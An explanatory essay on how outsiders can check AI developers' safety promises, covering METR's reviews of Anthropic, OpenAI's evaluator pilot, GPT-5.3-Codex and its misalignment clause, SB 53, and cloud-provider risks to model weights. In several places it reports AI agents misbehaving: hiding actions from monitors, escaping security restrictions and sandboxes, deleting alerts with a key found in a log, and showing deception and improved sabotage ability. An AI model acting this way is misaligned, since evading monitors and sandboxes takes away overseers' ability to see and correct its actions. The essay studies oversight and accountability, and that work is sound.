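Anthropic changed its rules before the August report, which has a passage on the "scope and transparency" of redactions. The current rule is in section 3.5 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report and could notice if the hidden text contradicted the public version, so misusing redactions would be risky. Heavy redactions also trigger a full outside review in some cases.

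Mowshowitz was sceptical of these reports at first, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* he welcomes how much alarming information Anthropic disclosed without any duty to do so, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Publishing embarrassing facts makes that presumption more reasonable, since a company that wanted only good publicity would have cut them, but it can't establish that the report is complete.

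Companies can also leave things out by mistake. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. In August, while collecting transcripts to give METR, it found a group that its search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe. An auditor who had checked only the original 141,000 could have confirmed the July account and still missed the fourth break-in.

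### What METR could see

METR reviewed two sections of the August report on different terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the report's internal version, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions while Anthropic was reviewing the text. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

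For the section on automated research, METR saw the private report and extensive other data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold.

Someone who reads only a company's report can check its reasoning but not its facts. For example, if Anthropic wrote that its monitors covered all internal use, Jurkovic and colleagues could ask whether that was enough, but they couldn't look for uses the monitors had missed.

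METR's most detailed objections to Anthropic's method concern the February report. Anthropic had argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable model of its own, automating research and development in any field. It relied partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) found several faults:

- the sample was too small, and the questions too coarse;
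- the framing of the survey made its results less reliable, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions;
- Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no";
- the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it fully automated it.

If all 15 respondents to a survey said no, as many as 18% of similar staff could still say yes, at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/15)). The fourth objection looks even stronger in hindsight, because Anthropic met its own threshold in November through acceleration, without claiming that a model could replace all its researchers.

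METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied on the evidence in the original report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. A headline that said only "METR agrees that the risk is very low" would be accurate but would omit METR's finding that the original evidence was insufficient. It therefore helps to check any outside review for separate verdicts on the conclusion and the evidence.

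### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei promised in September that Anthropic would bring in embedded evaluators, and OpenAI made a similar promise. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees now had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

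Anthropic can't veto what METR's evaluators publish about risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can object to them publicly without revealing the redacted text. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters report, describes this arrangement as the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but have similar publication rights. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

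In October, SecureBio, an outside group, reviewed the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. It was in the lowest tier, which gave it the weakest right to publish what it found. Anthropic disclosed the missing filters in that chapter, and The Next Web considers them the most serious matter in the document. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards.

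These terms followed a dispute. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The day before the announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and be open about redactions and limits on access.

OpenAI's first trial was more restrictive. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research each sent one researcher. OpenAI accompanied both researchers on site, and they used devices that never left the building. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found a way for AI agents to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors, and a way for OpenAI's Codex programming agents to escape security restrictions.

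A public description of the monitoring system would probably not have revealed either flaw. OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October, which describes a version of the system from about three months earlier. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not disclose any redactions independently. The evaluators expect future evaluations to be more open.

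Access to a company's offices can also make evaluators dependent on the company. Both companies choose their evaluators, and a group that publishes harsh findings may worry about not being invited back. Clubic reports that Anthropic requires evaluators to hold no stake in the company and not to depend on it financially. In April Anthropic also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request external reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. This takes some control away from the executives, but the Trust is still part of Anthropic's governance.

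### Other outside checks

The simplest public evidence is a system card or safeguards report written by the developer. SB 53 requires large developers to state, when they release a new frontier model, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part in assessing its catastrophic risks. If any did, a reader can search for the evaluator's own account.

Governments can test models before release without publishing their methods. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that a June 2026 executive order asks for a month of access to advanced models, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. A month may be enough to find jailbreaks, but testing a model reveals little about how well the company protects its weights. Government testers sometimes publish unwelcome results. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, reported an incident that occurred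 while it was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

A security certifier can check a developer's offices and access records against a published standard. But general standards contain little about AI, and the public often sees only the certificate.

In September six companies, including Google, Meta and xAI, signed a White House accord, which UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes as an agreement to conduct independent evaluations. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the board. The accord is voluntary. A company could choose a firm to check controls that the company itself had defined, then publish one sentence reporting no problems. How much weight the accord deserves depends on who appoints a company's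 auditor, what the auditor measures and how much of the result the company must publish.

The other checks compare as follows:

| Check | Who chooses the checker | What the checker compares the safeguards with | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card or safeguards report | The developer reports on itself | The developer's own framework | What the developer includes |
| Government testing | The government | The government's own tests | What the agency releases |
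| Security certificate | The developer hires a certifier | A published general standard | Often only the certificate |
| METR's review of the misalignment section | Anthropic | Anthropic's own argument | The review, which Anthropic could have vetoed |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's judgement of the risks | METR's findings, with redactions that it can dispute |
| The pilot at OpenAI | OpenAI | The evaluators' own search for flaws | A broad summary |

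### How much assurance a check gives

Access to a model comes in roughly three levels. With black-box access, evaluators can only send it questions and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of its inner workings, and white-box access adds a full view. The company should provide more information at each level, from a few basic facts to comprehensive documents. Checking a safeguard may also require access to the systems around the model, because an evaluator can't tell from the weights who is able to copy them.

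Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance. In a limited assurance engagement, the auditor does enough work to report finding no sign of a problem. Reasonable assurance requires enough evidence to state that the company met the criteria. METR's reviews aren't formal engagements of either kind, but a lightweight review of one document can support, at most, something like a limited assurance conclusion.

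The more access a reviewer has, the more a review that finds nothing should lower the estimated chance of a serious flaw. If *p* is the chance that a safeguard has such a flaw and *d* is the chance that the reviewer would find it, the chance of a flaw after a clean review is *p*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *pd*). Suppose *p* is 30%. A reviewer who reads only documents might find one flaw in five, so a clean review would lower the chance of a flaw only to about 26%. A reviewer with access to the code might find four in five, so a clean review would lower it to about 8%.

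This assumes that the reviewer would be free to report a flaw. If the company could prevent that, a published review that lists no flaws would be weaker evidence than the calculation suggests. Readers therefore need to check the terms of each review, since newer reviews do not always have better ones. Jurkovic and colleagues published their review five days after Anthropic announced that it would no longer veto METR's embedded team, but they had agreed to do the work under the older terms, which included a veto.

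### Why an auditor can't repair a vague clause

Better access doesn't help much if the company never said what its safeguards should achieve. Suppose a developer promises "robust monitoring" of its AI agents, and two auditors with complete access agree that the monitors catch 90% of harmful actions. One auditor calls the monitoring robust because they imagine an agent that attempts ten such actions. If the monitors catch each action independently, they will almost certainly catch at least one, and staff can then shut the agent down.

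The other auditor worries about actions that can't be undone, such as sending the weights to a stranger. The chance that at least one of the ten actions gets past the monitors is about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰), so this auditor says the monitoring has failed. Neither auditor has made a mistake, because the developer never specified whether the monitors had to catch the agent or stop every harmful action, so each auditor chose their own standard.

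A company that chooses its auditor can then also choose the standard it is audited against. It could ask several firms how they usually interpret "robust" and hire the one with the easiest test. Even honest auditors may pick different tests from one year to the next, which would make their results as hard to compare as those of two audits at "SL3".

METR faced part of this problem when it reviewed the February report. The miscounted survey response was an error by any standard, but to judge the sample too small, METR had to decide how much evidence is enough to show that a risk is "very low". METR's view was sensible, and it published its reasons, but another reviewer could have accepted a smaller sample.

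Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that bank examiners have rules to apply, such as the international standard that a bank's core capital must be at least 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets. An examiner who finds 4% doesn't have to argue about whether the bank is "adequately" funded. The regulator also appoints the examiner and can order the bank to raise more capital, whereas METR can only publish its findings.

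A company can still set such a rule by publishing the result a safeguard must achieve and keeping the test itself secret. For example, it might promise that its monitoring will catch at least 99% of staged attempts to copy a model's weights, and give the list of attempts only to the auditor.

The company could publish a cryptographic hash of the secret document before the test, to show that it didn't make the test easier after seeing the results. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one comma produces a different code. The auditor could later recalculate the hash to confirm that the document hadn't changed. This wouldn't prove that the staged attempts were realistic, so the auditor would also have to publish an opinion on how hard they were.

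## Deciding whether a developer kept its promise

An outsider who accuses a developer of breaking its framework has to show that the framework required a certain safeguard and that the developer didn't have it. After comparing the clause with the evidence, a reader can reach one of four findings:

- Met: public evidence shows that the developer did what the clause requires.
- Not met: public evidence shows that it didn't, on the most natural reading of the clause.
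- Undecidable from the text: reasonable readings lead to different verdicts, and more facts about the developer wouldn't settle which reading is right.
- Undecidable without private evidence: the clause is clear enough to apply, but only the company has the facts.

Imagining that the developer has opened all its records helps show whether unclear wording or missing evidence is preventing a judgment. If two informed readers would then agree on whether the developer kept its promise, only the evidence is missing. If they would still disagree, the developer needs to rewrite the clause.

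### GPT-5.3-Codex and the misalignment clause

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and its first release to be treated as High for cyberattacks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing the model without safeguards that its framework required, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026). The law had taken effect in January.

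The disputed clause is in a table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that lists the risk and safeguards for each threshold. For High cyber ability, the safeguards include misalignment protections that meet the High standard "for large-scale internal deployment". This requirement covers use inside OpenAI, so the complaint is strongest when it concerns the company's own staff and agents rather than its customers.

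The High standard for misalignment works like the one for misuse, but OpenAI can choose from five claims instead of three:

- the model can't carry out tasks autonomously;
- it applies human values consistently, even in new situations;
- it follows instructions consistently, and those instructions rule out severe harm;
- people and monitoring systems detect and prevent harmful actions;
- it lacks the access it would need to cause harm.

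OpenAI replied that the safeguards weren't required. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published with the model, the company called its own wording "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that has High cyber ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

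### Which reading fits the framework

The framework does use the phrase "in conjunction with", but in the column about risks. OpenAI writes there that a model with both abilities might get around sandboxes and monitoring, and so undermine the company's control of every other risk. This gives OpenAI's reading some support, because if the danger arises only when a model has both abilities, guarding against it in a model with one of them seems unnecessary.

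The Midas Project's reading fits the rest of the document better. The column that lists the safeguards has no condition about autonomy, although OpenAI included other conditions there, such as "for external deployment". The five claims that OpenAI lists as ways to meet the standard are even stronger evidence. One of them is that the model lacks autonomy, so the company must argue for this and support it with evidence. If a model without autonomy were exempt from the standard, OpenAI would almost never need that claim.

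Another table in the framework gives weaker support for the same conclusion. In it, OpenAI lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a response to long-range autonomy in any model with High ability in a tracked category. A separate clause for cyber models would add little unless it also covered models with less autonomy. OpenAI could answer that the table lists only "potential" responses, and that the cyber clause makes one of them compulsory.

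Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that he didn't find the criteria ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if they were, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. OpenAI promised to make its meaning more explicit in future versions, but it doesn't appear to have published a new version by early December, leaving the disputed sentence unchanged for ten months.

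### What the system card shows

Under OpenAI's reading, the exemption applies only if the model lacks long-range autonomy, so the company also needs evidence that the model lacks it. OpenAI relied on substitute tests, such as a public benchmark of command-line tasks, and on the judgement of internal experts. It admitted that it had no "robust evaluations and thresholding" for this ability, so there was no test result at which a model would have counted as autonomous.

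The system card contains evidence on both sides:

| Evidence | What it suggests about autonomy | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of OpenAI's 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor | OpenAI itself saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy" | One success in 16 attempts counted as a pass |
| In one simulation, the model found a key in a log and used it to delete the alerts it had set off | It could get around monitoring without being told how | It exploited a flaw in the test, and failed after OpenAI fixed it |
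| The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation got new results from it after tens of hours of analysis | It could make progress on a task for a long time | The center's experts may have directed the work |
| It solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios in CyScenarioBench, a test by the security company Irregular | It struggled to plan and complete a long attack | Harder scenarios than a real attack might require |

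OpenAI was also inconsistent in its caution. It treated the model as High partly because it couldn't rule out that the model could automate a cyberattack end to end. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out enough steps for something like a cyberattack without human direction, including deceiving people where necessary. These abilities aren't identical, but they overlap so much that it is odd to treat the model as having the first because it can't be ruled out, and as lacking the second because it hasn't been demonstrated.

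The system card also reports that OpenAI had been monitoring models used inside the company for five months. The monitoring covered all internal use of Codex through its standard software, but it checked actions only after they had happened. OpenAI acknowledged that this didn't prevent harm in a way that would be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks".

OpenAI thought the monitoring showed that the model had little tendency towards misalignment. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also found low but nonzero rates of deceptive behaviour. However, it found that the model was better at sabotage than earlier ones. OpenAI's case for the exemption relied mainly on what the model couldn't do, and Apollo noted that gains in sabotage ability may weaken safety arguments of this kind.

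### The finding for OpenAI

OpenAI did not meet this commitment. On the more natural reading of the framework, it owed these safeguards once it used the model widely inside the company. It argued that it didn't need them and described its main monitoring system as inadequate for the purpose. The framework's appendix suggests using tests to show that the model "cannot act autonomously", but OpenAI said it had no robust tests for this.

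The finding could change if OpenAI wrote an unpublished report, before the model's wide internal use, arguing that the substitute tests were enough. The dispute would then be about whether those tests "sufficiently" addressed the risk, which the text can't settle. OpenAI also doesn't define "large-scale", so evidence that only a few employees used the model would mean that the clause never applied.

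One additional sentence in the framework could have settled the dispute:

> Before more than 100 employees or 100 agents use a model with High cyber ability, OpenAI will apply these safeguards unless the model scores below 20% on the autonomy test in Appendix D.

The numbers are only examples, but the sentence would define large-scale use, state how autonomy affects the requirement, and specify the evidence. If OpenAI had added only "for models with long-range autonomy", its interpretation would have been clear, but people would still have argued about whether GPT-5.3-Codex had that autonomy.

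A breach of the Preparedness Framework would not automatically breach SB 53. The document that OpenAI names as its legal framework was last updated in May 2026, so California would first have to establish which text was the legal framework in February. OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied with the law.

### What California has done

The attorney general's office said in February that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. As of early December, there appears to have been no public action over GPT-5.3-Codex.

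California has acted over a later event, the July attack on Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a formal demand for information about OpenAI's cybersecurity incidents. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November and that his office says the company left detailed questions unanswered.

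On its first page, the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws, one against unfair competition and one against public nuisances, but not SB 53. An argument based on SB 53 is still possible, because the unfair competition law also covers business practices that break other laws.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes protections from models while training and experimenting with them, and that it ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the risky practices, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem every major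 AI lab has identified.

The framework's wording matters less under these laws. To prove a public nuisance, the state has to show that OpenAI endangered the public, and a vaguely worded promise is no defence against that. The wording matters more for the allegation that OpenAI misled people, since a specific assurance is easier to prove false than a general one. A ruling against OpenAI on either ground would not settle whether it broke its misalignment clause in February.

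### Anthropic's weights on other companies' machines

Anthropic runs its models partly in data centres owned by Google, Microsoft and Amazon. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people at these companies could probably steal the models' weights, and that Anthropic had promised to prevent this. Zach Stein-Perlman had raised the point publicly more than two months earlier.

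The promise was part of Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, which in 2025 required the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers listed included hacktivists, organised criminals, terrorists, employees and "corporate espionage teams". Anthropic says the requirement also applies when it is unsure how dangerous a model is, until it has established that the model is sufficiently far below the threshold.

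The argument for a breach is that a cloud provider controls the machines that process Claude's weights, so a senior executive there could order staff to copy them. The executive and staff would then be a corporate espionage team. Ordinary arrangements between cloud companies and their customers don't provide strong protection against the provider's own leadership, so on this argument Anthropic wasn't highly protected against such a team.

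The last step is an inference from how cloud services usually work. The critic acknowledged that Anthropic might have negotiated unusual terms, but thought it unlikely. Another participant pointed out that these providers also host top-secret government work and presumably have excellent defences against their own staff. That gives more reason to expect good protection against a rogue technician than against an order from a provider's executives.

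### Who counts as an insider

When Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the standard in May 2025, it defined them by their access instead of their skill. A sophisticated insider was one with lasting access to systems that process the weights, or with the ability to request temporary access. Many of a cloud provider's engineers would fit that description if they counted as insiders at all, so the scope of the promise depends on one undefined word:

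| Possible thief at a cloud provider | If the provider's staff are insiders | If they are outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer who can request access to the machines that run Claude | Out of scope | In scope if working for a corporate espionage team |
| A guard who can enter the building but can't request such access | In scope as a basic insider | In scope if working for a corporate espionage team |
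| An executive who orders engineers to copy the weights | Probably out of scope, since the engineers are | In scope |

An Anthropic employee replied that the threat was out of scope and cited the May revision. The critic answered that "insiders" naturally means Anthropic's own employees, or at most its contractors. The policy also dealt with partners separately. It required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard in a partner's environment with different safeguards.

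The critic's reading is better. If everyone with access to the machines counted as an insider, Anthropic could move its weights to a careless host and exclude the host's engineers from the standard. That would defeat the standard's purpose, which *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes as protecting weights from being "illicitly obtained".

Anthropic's replies also seem to conflict. In another comment, someone at the company said that partners' employees were in scope if they had physical access to the machines but weren't authorised to access the weights. The commenter believed that Anthropic was highly protected against these employees, but added that the judgement was someone else's to make and that they didn't know all the details. Anthropic also said that it had made no exceptions to ASL-3 for its partners and that it couldn't discuss particular partnerships.

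### What "highly protected" requires

Anthropic would be reading the word "most" too generously if it argued that it could remain exposed to three cloud providers because they are a tiny share of everyone who might want to steal Claude. It would have had little reason to list the groups in scope if it could leave any of them out.

"Highly" is harder to interpret. Suppose copying the weights would take five engineers in different departments, each deciding independently whether to help. If each has a 10% chance of agreeing to help a colleague steal them, the chance that all five agree is 1 in 100,000 (0.1⁵). If a senior executive gives the order and each has an 80% chance of obeying, the chance that all five obey is about 33% (0.8⁵). Controls that are excellent against a dishonest engineer could therefore be poor when the employer is dishonest.

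Deciding whether Anthropic kept its promise requires private evidence. On the better reading, the promise covered the providers' staff, but outsiders don't know what the contracts allow, who holds the encryption keys, or whether Anthropic would notice someone copying the weights. The critic agreed that Anthropic would be in compliance if it was confident that no provider could extract the weights, even with the support of the provider's top executives.

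Private evidence would settle the clear cases. Anthropic met the standard if the hardware kept the weights encrypted and no provider could get the key, but not if one administrator could copy the weights unnoticed. In the five-engineer example, two readers with all the facts could still disagree about whether the protection was "high", so the finding would become undecidable from the text.

A short report by an outside assessor is the document most likely to settle the matter. The assessor would examine whether anyone at each provider, acting on orders from its leadership, could obtain a usable copy of the weights, and Anthropic could publish the answer without the technical details. Defining "insider" would have ended the argument about scope but given readers no evidence about the protection itself. It is harder to make the same complaint about Anthropic's current policy, because its plan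 for ASL-3 no longer lists the attackers it has to stop.

### Common errors of judgement

An incident doesn't by itself prove that a company broke its promise. After the Hugging Face attack, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were asking whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for internal deployment. The attack was a good reason to ask, but it happened during a test, and it's unclear whether OpenAI's clause covers testing as well as deployment. The clause also concerns severe harm, by which OpenAI means far more damage than the attack caused.

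An incident can fall outside a law that seems to cover it. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the attack.

A lack of incidents also does not prove that a company has kept its promise. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a company's safeguards are inadequate, and that serious incidents occur in 60% of years with inadequate safeguards and 10% of years with adequate ones. After a year with an incident, the chance that the safeguards are inadequate rises to 72% (0.18/0.25). After a year without one, it falls to 16% (0.12/0.75). Both outcomes are evidence, but neither is conclusive. A quiet year is even weaker evidence about safeguards against cloud providers, which may choose not to steal the weights, even if it would be easy, because they would lose a major customer.

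Some readings of an ambiguous clause are better than others. A company's lawyers can find a second meaning in almost any sentence, so the reader has to test each meaning against the rest of the document. The company's later explanation is evidence of what it intended, but until then outsiders could rely only on the words it had published.

Official action and inaction are also easy to misread. The attorney general's refusal to comment in February didn't clear OpenAI, and the November lawsuit makes allegations that OpenAI can contest. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta as saying that the attack was one of 80 known incidents. Even if that count is right, someone would have to compare each incident with a particular promise before calling it a breach.

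Finally, a developer can break its promise even if its model isn't dangerous, though readers may confuse the two. OpenAI could have failed to provide the safeguards its framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex even if the model posed little danger inside the company. The critic of Anthropic made the same distinction, objecting that the company had promised stronger defences than it provided, not that its defences were too weak.
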